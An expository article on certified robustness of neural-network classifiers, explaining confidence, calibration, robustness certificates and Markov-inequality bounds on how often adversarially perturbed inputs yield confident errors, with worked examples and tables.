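# Certified robustness and what it guarantees about high-confidence classifier predictions

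## Classifiers, confidence and robustness certificates

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by kind of animal, or skin lesions into benign and malignant. Most of the classifiers that robustness researchers study are neural networks, which output both a class and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Since about 2013, researchers have known that tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, can change the class a network assigns. Certified robustness is the field that tries to prove that, for a given network and input, no change below a stated size alters the predicted class.

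High-confidence predictions matter more than others because systems act on them without review. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that uses a classifier's confidence to decide whether to trust its prediction or pass the case to a human expert. The expert would never see a mistake made with high confidence. *CalCErt* (2026), a method for certifying medical image classifiers, starts from the same observation that decisions in healthcare depend on confidence as well as accuracy. This raises the questions of how often a confident prediction can be wrong and whether a proof of robustness puts any limit on that.

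### Scores, confidence and loss

For each class, the network computes a real number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers, so class i gets probability e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where zᵢ is its logit. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence, here 0.844. A prediction is p-confident if its confidence is at least p, so this one is 0.8-confident but not 0.9-confident. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, which is 2 here.

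Training usually uses cross-entropy loss to measure how bad an output is. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label (the class the input belongs to). The loss is −ln 0.844 = 0.17 if the true label is the first class, and −ln 0.042 = 3.17 if it is the third. It grows without limit as the probability of the true label goes to zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

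This arithmetic does not tie the confidence of 0.844 to how often the network is right. Doubling all three logits gives the same predicted class with a confidence of 0.980, and halving them gives 0.629. Engineers use temperature scaling to rescale the logits by a single number, which they fit on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this changes confidence but does not change accuracy.

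A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten predictions made with confidence 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, and overconfidence became the standard complaint. That complaint no longer applies to all models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation models tend to be underconfident on data like their training data, and become roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident when the data shift. A raw confidence of 0.99 therefore needs checking before anyone reads it as a frequency, and even with perfect calibration, one in a hundred such predictions is wrong.

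### Perturbations and certificates

Calling a change to an input small requires a measure of distance, and three are common. Each is a norm of the difference between two inputs. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ₂ norm gives the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The ball of radius δ around x is the set of points within distance δ of it. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that for inputs with two coordinates, these balls are a diamond, a circle and a square. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that for images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

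An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies, although it classified the original correctly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the idea to two independent groups, one working on classifier security and the other on deep image networks. They stress that such inputs rarely arise by chance but take little computation to find deliberately. Geometrically, finding one means searching for the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

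A classifier is locally robust at x with radius δ if it predicts the same class at every point in the ball of radius δ around x. Attacking the network can reveal failures, but an attack that finds none is weak evidence of robustness, because many published defences were later broken by better attacks. A certificate is a proof of local robustness at a given input, and the radius it establishes is the certified radius. Li and colleagues describe certification as minimising, over the whole ball, the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of any other class. If the minimum is above zero, no other class wins anywhere in the ball.

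Solving that problem exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so most methods compute a lower bound on the minimum instead. These methods are sound but incomplete. When one fails to certify an input, the input may be fragile, or the bound may just be too loose. Some certificates, including those from randomized smoothing, also hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and it has to estimate that vote by sampling. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampling gave a misleading estimate, not the share of inputs that fail.

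A certificate of this kind guarantees that the predicted class won't change, but the confidence still can. Emde and colleagues exploited this with attacks that never change the predicted class and so leave accuracy the same. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, perturbations of size at most 2/255 that lowered the probability of the true label raised a standard network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. Adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed inputs, greatly reduced the effect, but one of the attacks still raised the calibration error of a network trained this way from 9.0% to 13.5%.

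### A running example

In an example with one input coordinate, the data sit at two points, −1 and +1, each with probability one half. The true label of any input x is its sign, + or −. The model gives class + the probability sigmoid(4x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and class − the remaining probability. These probabilities are the softmax of two logits, 2x for class + and −2x for class −, so the logit margin is 4|x| and the decision boundary is the point x = 0.

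| x | Probability of class + | Logit margin | Loss if the label is + |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |

In this example, an adversary can move each data point by up to δ = 0.5. In one dimension all three norms are the same, and the ball around +1 is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The worst-case loss at a data point is the largest loss anywhere in its ball, measured against the original point's label. The probability of class + rises with x, so the loss is largest at the left end of the interval, 0.5, where the correct class has probability 0.881 and the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. By symmetry, the worst-case loss at −1 is also 0.127. We write ε for a bound on the average worst-case loss over the data. Here ε = 0.127, about seven times the ordinary loss of 0.018.

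Finding the worst point was easy because the model is monotone on a line. In a deep network the search is hard, and as Brau and colleagues note, adversarial training only approximates it. A loss measured with attacks is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, but a proof that starts from ε needs an upper bound.

The model is also slightly miscalibrated. Its confidence at both data points is 0.982 and it is right every time.

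### Three claims about a ball

People say that a classifier is "robust at x" and mean different things by it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction at a perturbed point with. Write x′ for an arbitrary point of the ball around x. The claims are then:

1. Stability: the prediction at x′ equals the prediction at x.
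2. Agreement with the original label: the prediction at x′ equals the true label of x.
3. Correctness throughout: the prediction at x′ equals the true label of x′.

In the running example, all three properties hold at +1 with δ = 0.5. Small changes to the example can make some fail while others still hold. Suppose the labels were swapped before training, so that the model gives class + the probability sigmoid(−4x). Its prediction is still constant on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and every certificate of stability remains valid, but the prediction is wrong at every point. Now restore the original model and suppose that the true label changes at 0.7 instead of 0. The prediction is stable and matches the true label of the point +1 across the whole ball, but at 0.6 the model predicts + when the true label is −.

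A classifier can also be correct throughout a ball without its prediction being stable there. In the example as first stated, the ball around x = 0.3 runs from −0.2 to 0.8. The prediction and the true label both change at 0, so the model is not locally robust at x = 0.3, even though it makes no mistakes anywhere. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, parity functions, where the true label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits changes the label of any input, so even a classifier that is always correct changes its prediction somewhere in every ball of radius 1 or more.

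Stability guarantees correctness under two assumptions. If the classifier is right at x, stability means that its predictions throughout the ball agree with the original label. If the true label is also the same throughout the ball, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, those predictions are all correct. Truth proximity is easy to accept for changes to a photograph that nobody can see. For larger δ it is an empirical assumption that is sometimes false, and an adversary may then need far fewer changes to reach an error than to change the prediction. Diochnos and colleagues show this for rules that call a string of bits positive only when every bit on some list equals 1. By their formulas, if the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule only 5, an adversary needs about 50 flips on average to change the learned rule's answer on a random string, but at most 6 to reach a string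 that it gets wrong.

A robustness certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at an input x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of prediction, which would make the classifier unnecessary. Test data come with labels, so researchers usually evaluate agreement with the original label, which requires knowing the true label only at x.

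### One input, an average input, every input

Guarantees also differ in which inputs they cover. A certificate covers a single input, so a certificate for one patient's scan does not apply to the next patient's.

Other guarantees hold on average over random inputs. The simplest is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and can certify at radius δ. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was right on 67% of unperturbed images. The gap between clean and certified accuracy remains large in later work. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best certified accuracy at radius 108/255 was 49.0%, from a network that scored 71.6% on clean images. Robust conformal prediction also gives an average guarantee, but it returns a set of classes instead of a single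 one. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the guarantee that the set contains the true label of the original input with probability at least, say, 90%, whatever the adversary does within the radius. The 90% is an average over draws of the data, so coverage may be much lower for some kinds of input if it is higher for others.

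*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) gives the average guarantee that most closely addresses confident mistakes. A model has (p, q, δ)-separation if the probability is at most q that a random data point with label y lies within δ of a point that is p-confident for a class other than y. With q = 0.01, one data point in a hundred may have such a confident error nearby, and the guarantee does not identify which one. Wu and colleagues derive this property from a low average worst-case loss. Their definition covers only points on or near the data, which they argue is closer to what people mean by small perturbations of natural images.

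The most demanding guarantee would cover all inputs, but no classifier that uses more than one class on a connected input space can satisfy it, because inputs right beside the decision boundary are not locally robust. Confidence-based global robustness is still possible, since it requires local robustness only at inputs whose confidence is above a threshold. The running example has this property for δ = 0.5 with a threshold of 0.881, because confidence above 0.881 means |x| > 0.5, and a step of 0.5 from there cannot reach the boundary. The threshold equals the worst-case probability from before only because +1 lies exactly two steps of 0.5 from the boundary. The guarantee does not cover an input at 0.2, where the confidence is 0.690, but it does cover an input at 100, even though the nearest data point is 99 units away.

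## Why low worst-case loss makes confident errors rare

In the paper that defines (p, q, δ)-separation, Wu and colleagues link worst-case loss to confident mistakes, starting from the manifold assumption. This common assumption about natural data is that the inputs of each class lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, and that the manifolds of different classes are separate. Photographs of real things, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, since almost every grid of random pixel values looks like noise. An ideal classifier would be confident near the manifolds and unsure away from them, so its regions of confidence for different classes would also be separate.

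A trained network will break this rule somewhere, so Wu and colleagues relax it to a probabilistic version called (p, q, δ)-separation, which allows at most a fraction q of data points to have a p-confident error within distance δ. The remaining points may still have any number of errors within that distance, as long as the model makes them with confidence below p.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed training networks to minimise the average worst-case loss. They pointed out that if this average is close to zero, no allowed attack can fool the network. Real networks don't get that close. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, but only 45.8% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. Wu and colleagues therefore asked what still holds when the average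 worst-case loss is only fairly low.

### The argument step by step

Write W for the worst-case loss at a random data point (x, y). The argument has four steps.

1. The loss falls as the probability of the true label rises. So there is a function τ such that whenever the model gives the true label a probability of at most u, the loss is at least τ(u). For cross-entropy, τ(u) = −ln u.
2. The average of W over the data distribution is at most ε.
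3. A confident error makes W large. Suppose that at some x′ in the ball the model gives a wrong class a probability of at least p. The probabilities sum to 1, so the true label y gets at most 1 − p. The loss at x′ is then at least τ(1 − p), and W is at least as large as the loss at x′.
4. If the average of W is small, W can be large for only a few data points. Markov's inequality makes this exact: for any quantity W that is never negative and any a > 0, P(W ≥ a) ≤ E[W]/a, where E[W] is the average of W.

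To prove Markov's inequality, let I equal 1 when W ≥ a and 0 otherwise, so that a·I ≤ W in every case. Averaging both sides gives a·P(W ≥ a) ≤ E[W], and dividing by a gives the result. The same reasoning shows that at most a tenth of a population can earn ten times the average income or more, if nobody's income is negative.

Setting a = τ(1 − p) and combining the steps gives the bound:

P(confident error within δ) ≤ P(W ≥ τ(1 − p)) ≤ ε/τ(1 − p).

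The model therefore has (p, q, δ)-separation with q = ε/τ(1 − p). For cross-entropy, q = ε/(−ln(1 − p)). For example, when p = 0.99, an error made with at least 0.99 confidence leaves the true label a probability of at most 0.01, so the worst-case loss at that data point is at least 4.605. If ε = 0.1, at most 2.2% of data points can have a loss that large, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1.

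The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture, the norm or the number of classes. It doesn't use the manifold assumption either, but that assumption affects whether ε can be small. Suppose two equally likely data points with different labels are so close that their balls share a point. At the shared point, the model's probabilities for the two labels add up to at most 1, so the two losses average at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. In the running example this happens once δ reaches 1, because the point 0 then lies in the balls around both −1 and +1. No model could then bring ε below 0.693, and the bound on 0.9-confident errors could not fall below 30%. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, analyse a similar case, in which two inputs with different labels lie exactly δ apart. They show that the best classifier under the adversarial training objective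 gets the rarer input wrong, although another classifier gets both right.

The implication in step 3 also holds in only one direction, because a high loss does not require a confident error. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes gives the true label 0.1, for a loss of 2.303. A 0.9-confident error has at least this loss, so the bound does not distinguish complete indecision from a confident mistake. An attack that maximises cross-entropy looks for the point where the true label is least probable, which need not be the point where a wrong class is most probable. Stutz and colleagues use such attacks, but they also search directly for the highest probability of any wrong class, because their classifier rejects low-confidence inputs.

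### Establishing that the loss is low

Step 2 requires an upper bound on the average worst-case loss, but an attack gives only a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the gap between the two is small in practice. They ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

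The gap can be large for some models. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examines text classifiers with extremely high or extremely low confidence, in some cases as a by-product of their training method. These models appeared more robust than ordinary ones under several attacks. The paper attributes much of the gain to disruption of the attacks' search and argues that the models were still vulnerable to adversarial examples. This is a problem for the argument above because an extremely confident model's undiscovered errors are also likely to be confident, and the measured ε leaves out their very large losses.

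*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) shows how to compute a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss of a network built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The method replaces each unit's exact behaviour with looser linear constraints. The outputs that satisfy these constraints include every output the network can produce within the ball, and some that it cannot. Finding the smallest gap between the true label's logit and another class's logit over this larger set is a linear program. Any feasible solution of its dual problem gives a lower bound on that gap, and one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. Putting the lower bounds for the other classes into the cross-entropy formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

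Wong and Kolter report how much this pessimism raises the proved limit on error rates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they proved that no attack within δ = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm could push their network's error above 5.82%. The strongest attack they ran reached 4.11%. The method needs a network trained for it. For a network of the same design with ordinary training, the proved limit was 100%.

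Even computing the exact worst-case loss at every test point would only give an estimate of ε, because ε is an average over the whole data distribution. Cross-entropy is harder to estimate reliably than an error rate, because a few rare inputs with enormous losses can contribute much of the average and still be missing from the sample.

### How the choice of loss changes the bound

Besides cross-entropy, Wu and colleagues consider squared loss, the square of 1 minus the true label's probability. A p-confident error leaves the true label a probability of at most 1 − p, so its squared loss is at least p² and the bound becomes ε/p². The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.1, including those for a loss based on the difference of two logits.

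| Confidence p of the error | Cross-entropy, ε/(−ln(1 − p)) | Squared loss, ε/p² | Logit difference, ε/ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.400 | no bound |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.123 | 0.046 |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.014 |

The cross-entropy bound tends to zero as p approaches 1, but slowly. Each additional nine in p adds 2.303 to the denominator, so with ε = 0.1 and k nines, the bound is 0.043/k. Reducing it to one in a thousand would take about 43 nines. Lowering the loss is far more effective, since halving ε halves the bound at every p.

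The squared-loss bound never falls below ε, and any bounded loss has a similar limit. If the loss cannot exceed M, then neither can τ(1 − p), so the bound is at least ε/M for every p. For example, a model could be completely certain of the wrong class on a share ε/M of data points and have zero loss everywhere else. Its average loss would be ε, so a low average cannot rule it out. Under cross-entropy, a single such point with non-zero probability would make the average infinite.

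Wu and colleagues conclude from this that squared loss gives the weaker guarantee. That is true if ε is the same number for both losses, but a given model has a different ε under each loss. In the running example with δ = 0.5, the lowest probability of the true label within the ball is 0.881, so the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.127 and the worst-case squared loss is (1 − 0.881)² = 0.0142. Cross-entropy then limits 0.9-confident errors to 5.5% of data points, and squared loss limits them to 1.8%. At p = 0.99, the limits are 2.8% and 1.4%. Cross-entropy gives the lower limit only when p is above about 0.9999. The true share is zero at every p, since the model makes no errors in either ball.

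The logit difference in the table comes from research on attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares seven functions that an attacker can minimise to push an input into a chosen target class. Wu and colleagues remark that any of them can be adapted as a training loss with similar conclusions, but leave the check to the reader. The adaptation replaces the attacker's target with the true label. One of the functions then becomes the largest wrong-class probability minus the true label's probability, or zero if that is negative. At a p-confident error this loss is at least p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which gives the bound ε/(2p − 1). The loss never exceeds 1, so, as with squared loss, the bound tends to ε as p approaches 1.

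Carlini and Wagner found that the version of the loss using logits instead of probabilities was the most effective for attacks. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities, so at a p-confident error the wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). This grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the bound on the rate of such errors tends to zero, as it does for cross-entropy.

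These margin losses depend on the wrong classes as well as the true label, so they do not strictly fit step 1, but step 3 still works because a p-confident error bounds both probabilities. Two of the other functions have ln 2 subtracted and can be negative, so Markov's inequality applies only after the constant is added back. Another also needs correcting because, as printed, it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

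A margin loss can also give a much tighter bound than cross-entropy. In the running example, the true label's logit leads by at least 2 everywhere in both balls. The worst-case logit loss is therefore zero at both data points, so ε = 0 and the bound is zero for every p above 0.5. Cross-entropy is positive whenever the model is less than certain, even where it is right, and its 5.5% comes entirely from this uncertainty.

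Wu and colleagues also say their argument is compatible with entropy regularization, which adds to the loss a term for how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Their reason is that raising the probability of the true label lowers the entropy, but this holds only once the true label is already likely. With two classes, the entropy is 0.056 whether the model gives 0.99 to the right class or to the wrong one, so low entropy doesn't distinguish a confident correct prediction from a confident error. The cross-entropy term still limits confident errors, and the proof holds with entropy added because entropy is never negative, so the sum is at least as large as the cross-entropy alone.

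### Errors of any confidence

Nothing so far covers a network that gets a perturbed input wrong with a confidence of, say, 0.55. For such errors, Wu and colleagues prove a second result, their Proposition 2. If the model predicts a wrong class anywhere in the ball, the true label's probability there is at most 1/2, because a class with more than half the probability would be the prediction. The loss is therefore at least τ(1/2), and Markov's inequality gives

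P(any error within δ) ≤ ε/τ(1/2).

For cross-entropy, the bound is ε/0.693, or 1.44ε. With three or more classes, it also covers errors made with confidence below 0.5, such as when the classifier gives a wrong class 0.4 and the true label 0.35. Wu and colleagues show that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

The error rate under attack also gives a lower bound on the average worst-case loss. The attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues succeeded on 54.2% of test images. Each of those images has a worst-case loss of at least 0.693, so the average over the test set is at least 0.542 × 0.693 = 0.376. If ε were exactly 0.376, Proposition 2 would allow errors near about 54% of data points, but confident errors near at most 16% at p = 0.9 and 8% at p = 0.99.

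Training uses a finite sample, so the loss over the full distribution never gets as low as one would like. Wu and colleagues point out that a moderately low loss still gives strong control over confident errors, but only weak control over hesitant ones. They therefore propose having the classifier abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Both results are upper limits, though, so they don't show that a given network's errors are mostly hesitant. All of its errors could be confident, as long as they stay under the lower limit for confident errors.

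### Wrong data points and wrong confident predictions

The argument limits the share of all data points that have a confident error somewhere within δ. Someone who receives a confident prediction usually wants to know what share of confident predictions are wrong. The denominator of that share includes only the predictions that pass the confidence threshold, not all data points.

Consider unperturbed inputs only. Bayes' rule gives

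P(wrong | confident) = P(confident | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(confident).

The numerator on the right is the probability that a prediction is both confident and wrong. The bound limits this probability because a confident wrong prediction at x is a confident error at distance zero. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the numerator is at most 0.022. If the network is 0.99-confident on 80% of inputs, at most 2.7% of its confident predictions are wrong, but if it is that confident on only 5% of inputs, up to 43% of them could be wrong.

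Such cases are possible. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely data points and a network's output is constant within each ball, so that its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss.

| Data points | Prediction | Confidence | Loss per point | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | right | 0.95 | 0.051 | 49.2 |
| 30 | right | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.99 | 4.605 | 46.1 |

The total loss is 95.6, for an average just under 0.1. The network makes a 0.99-confident error on 1% of the data points, well within the limit of 2.2%. But it makes only 40 predictions with that confidence, and 10 of them are wrong, an error rate of 25%. Its 960 less confident predictions are all correct. Wu and colleagues say their result means in practice that "a model prediction of higher confidence is more likely to be correct". This network meets every premise of their proof, but its more confident predictions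 are less likely to be correct. Their description may well fit most real networks, but supporting it requires evidence of how often a network is confident and right, which the bound on confident errors does not provide.

A sufficiently low loss also provides some of that evidence. When the true label gets a probability below p, the loss exceeds −ln p, so by Markov's inequality this happens for at most a share ε/(−ln p) of data points, where ε is the average loss. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.9, that share is 9.5%, so at least 90.5% of predictions are both right and 0.9-confident. At most 0.43% are 0.9-confident and wrong, so the error rate among 0.9-confident predictions is at most about 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.99, the same average loss guarantees only that 0.5% of predictions are both right and that confident, and the limit on the error rate among confident predictions rises to 30%.

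How often a network is confident depends on more than its loss. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues found in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) that a network's confidence depends strongly on building blocks such as activation functions and pooling, and on adversarial training. So two networks with the same ε can have quite different error rates among their confident predictions.

When inputs can be perturbed, one must also choose which points to count. Stutz and colleagues evaluate networks with a ratio close to the share of confident predictions that are wrong. The numerator is the number of test points that an attacker can turn into an error with confidence above the threshold. The denominator is the number of test points that have any version within δ classified, rightly or wrongly, with confidence above the threshold. They set the threshold so low that at most 1% of correctly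 classified clean examples fall below it. Nearly every test point therefore stays in the denominator, and the ratio almost equals the share that the bound concerns, which is taken over all data points. With a stricter threshold, the ratio and that share could differ as much as they do for the made-up network.

Each data point counts once in both ratios, which matches the game Wu and colleagues assume, in which the adversary draws x at random from the data and then perturbs it. The bound does not cover an adversary who can choose the starting x. If 2% of data points have a 0.99-confident error nearby and the adversary submits only perturbed versions of those points, every confident prediction the system returns can be wrong.

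## What the bound says about one confident prediction

The bound ε/(−ln(1 − p)) describes a random data point, whereas someone who acts on a confident prediction has a single input. Wu and colleagues consider only the random data point, but their definition of separation also implies something about any given input, including one that an adversary has picked.

Let z be an input that the model assigns to class j with confidence at least p. It could be a photograph, an altered photograph or plain noise. Now take any data point (x, y) within δ of z whose label y is not j. The input z lies in the ball around x, and the model is p-confident there for a class other than y. So (x, y) suffers a confident error, and z is the witness. Under (p, q, δ)-separation at most a share q of data points suffer confident errors, which gives

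P(x is within δ of z and y ≠ j) ≤ q.

An input confidently classified as j cannot have much data from other classes near it. The inequality holds for all confident inputs at once, because each data point counts only once, however many confident inputs are near it. If ten confident inputs far from each other each had other-class data nearby, the probabilities of those ten groups of data would add up to at most q.

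This also limits how mixed the data around z can be. If a share m of all data lies within δ of z, at least (m − q)/m of that nearby data has the predicted label j. For ε = 0.1 and p = 0.99, q is 0.022, so if m is 0.2, at least 89% of the nearby data has label j. If m is 0.02, the inequality allows all of the nearby data to have other labels.

### A distance from the other classes

Inferring the true label of z, or a distance, from nearby data requires an assumption about how the data are distributed. Statisticians met the same obstacle in conformal prediction, whose coverage guarantee is also only an average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that users often want a guarantee for a given individual, and that exact guarantees of that kind are impossible without assumptions on the distribution. A theorem in *Theoretical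 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concerns methods that promise 90% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution. If no single input has positive probability, such a method must include each class, right or wrong, in its prediction set with probability at least 90% at every input. The theorem does not apply directly to a classifier with a known worst-case loss, but an average loss similarly does not show how the classifier performs on small enough groups of data.

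The following assumption is sufficient. Call the set of inputs whose true label is not j the other-class region. Around every point w of this region, the ball of radius r holds data points not labelled j with total probability above q. The distance then follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that z were within δ − r of some such w.
2. Any data point x within r of w would then be within δ of z, because by the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, w) + d(w, z) ≤ r + (δ − r) = δ.
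3. So the ball of radius δ around z would contain the whole ball around w, and with it more than q of data not labelled j. Separation rules this out.

Therefore z is more than δ − r from every point of the other-class region. For example, if δ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the distance is more than 0.3.

If r is at most δ, the prediction at z must also be correct. If the true label of z were not j, z would belong to the other-class region, and we could take w = z. The distance from z to itself would then have to exceed δ − r, which is impossible because that distance is zero and δ − r is not negative. This argument uses the assumption only at z, so it is enough that more than q of the data lies within r of z and shares its true label. Whether enough data lies within r of z can be checked with unlabelled data, but the claim that this data shares z's true label is a version of truth proximity and needs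 a separate argument.

The radius r appears in earlier work as the probability-radius of a point, which Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) define in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* as the smallest radius at which the ball around the point holds a given probability. They argue that probability mass matters more than distance for nearest-neighbour methods, which classify an input by the labels of the closest training points. Chazal, Massart and Michel (2015), in *Rates of convergence for robust geometric inference*, use the same quantity as a version of distance to the data that a few outliers cannot distort. Two points with very different probability-radii cannot be close together, and here separation keeps the probability-radius of z large while the assumption keeps the probability-radius of w small.

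In the running example with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, q is 0.055. Half the data is exactly at −1, so r = 0 is enough there, and any input that the model assigns to class + with 0.9 confidence must be more than 0.5 from −1. The model actually reaches that confidence only at x = 0.549, about 1.55 from −1.

The other-class region in the example is the whole negative half-line, most of which contains no data. The nearest data to −0.4 is 0.6 away, which is more than δ, so the argument does not rule out a wrong 0.9-confident prediction of + there. If δ is increased to 1, q rises to 0.30, which is still below the half of the data that sits at −1. Confident predictions of + must then be more than 1 away from −1, which rules out every such error between −2 and 0. The argument works up to a δ of about 1.19, where q reaches one half.

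### Rare subclasses

Most real data are spread over many points instead of concentrated on two. Suppose that 2% of the scans in a skin-lesion data set show a rare malignant type, and that a network classifies all of them as benign with confidence 0.99. Each of these scans has a loss of 4.605, so they add 0.092 to the average. If all the other scans add no more than 0.008, the average worst-case loss is at most 0.1 and q is 2.2%. The rare type's 2% share is below that limit, so the network meets the separation property even though every prediction it makes on the rare type is confident and wrong.

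How tightly the rare scans cluster makes no difference. Even if they were all identical, they would account for only 2% of the probability, so a ball around them contains more than q only once it reaches other malignant types. However, separation does cap the combined share of all subclasses treated this way at 2.2%.

To rule out such a failure for a subclass with share s, the average worst-case loss ε must be below s × (−ln(1 − p)). At p = 0.99 and s = 0.1%, this limit is 0.0046. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has an average worst-case loss of at least 0.376 on the test set, so at the same p the argument could rule out the failure only for groups that make up more than 8% of the data, when a whole class makes up 10%.

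Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) mention an extreme case in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If 95% of the images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust. No perturbation changes its answer, so every stability certificate is valid at any radius, and it misclassifies only the 5% of images that show cats. Its q is therefore 0.05 for every δ and p. The cats' total probability is also 0.05, which does not exceed q, so the assumption fails at every cat.

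### Thinly spread data

Common classes can also fail the assumption if their data are spread over many dimensions. Chazal and colleagues describe the spread with a condition from the literature on estimating shapes, under which a ball of radius ρ around any point of the data's support holds probability at least aρᵇ (or 1, if that is smaller). Here a is a constant and b acts as the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, not the number of pixels. Setting aρᵇ equal to q gives a radius of (q/a)^(1/b), and r can be any larger radius. In simulations by Chazal and colleagues, the radius needed for a small probability grew roughly in proportion to that probability on a line segment, as its square root on a surface, and as its cube root in a solid.

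Because of the exponent 1/b, r grows very quickly as b increases. The table is calculated for data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, using ℓ∞ balls around the cube's centre. A ball of radius r contains a fraction (2r)ᵇ of the data.

| Dimension b | Radius that holds 1% of the data | Share of the data within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.32 | about 10⁻¹² |
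| 100 | 0.48 | about 10⁻¹²⁰ |

With ten dimensions and δ = 8/255, the assumption can hold with r at most δ only if q is below one in a trillion, and no feasible training loss gives a q that small.

Measurements by Wu and colleagues show that CIFAR-10 is out of reach as well. They drew 300 test images and searched within an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.03 for points where a wrong class got a probability of at least 0.9. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues they found such points for 26 images. On a network with ordinary training they found them for 277. Allowing for sampling error with Chebyshev's inequality, they conclude with 90% probability that the first network has separation with p = 0.9, δ = 8/255 and q = 14/75, or 0.187. (The search may have missed some errors, so this q is an estimate and not a proof.)

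A ball would therefore have to hold more than 18.7% of the data, but each of the ten classes has only 10%, and a ball of radius δ cannot hold images from two classes. Two images in one ball are at most twice the radius apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four standard image sets, including CIFAR-10, differently labelled images are at least 3 to 7 times the usual attack radius apart, except for a handful of very noisy examples. So no point w satisfies the assumption. Even with the raw rate of 26 in 300 as q, a single ball would have to hold 87% of a class. No two of those images could then differ by more than 16/255 in any pixel value, and photographs of ships or dogs vary far more than that.

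A wide gap between classes does not help with this, because r depends on the spread within a class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measures the gap and the spread separately and calls data misaligned when a sample is closer to a sample of another class than to its own class.

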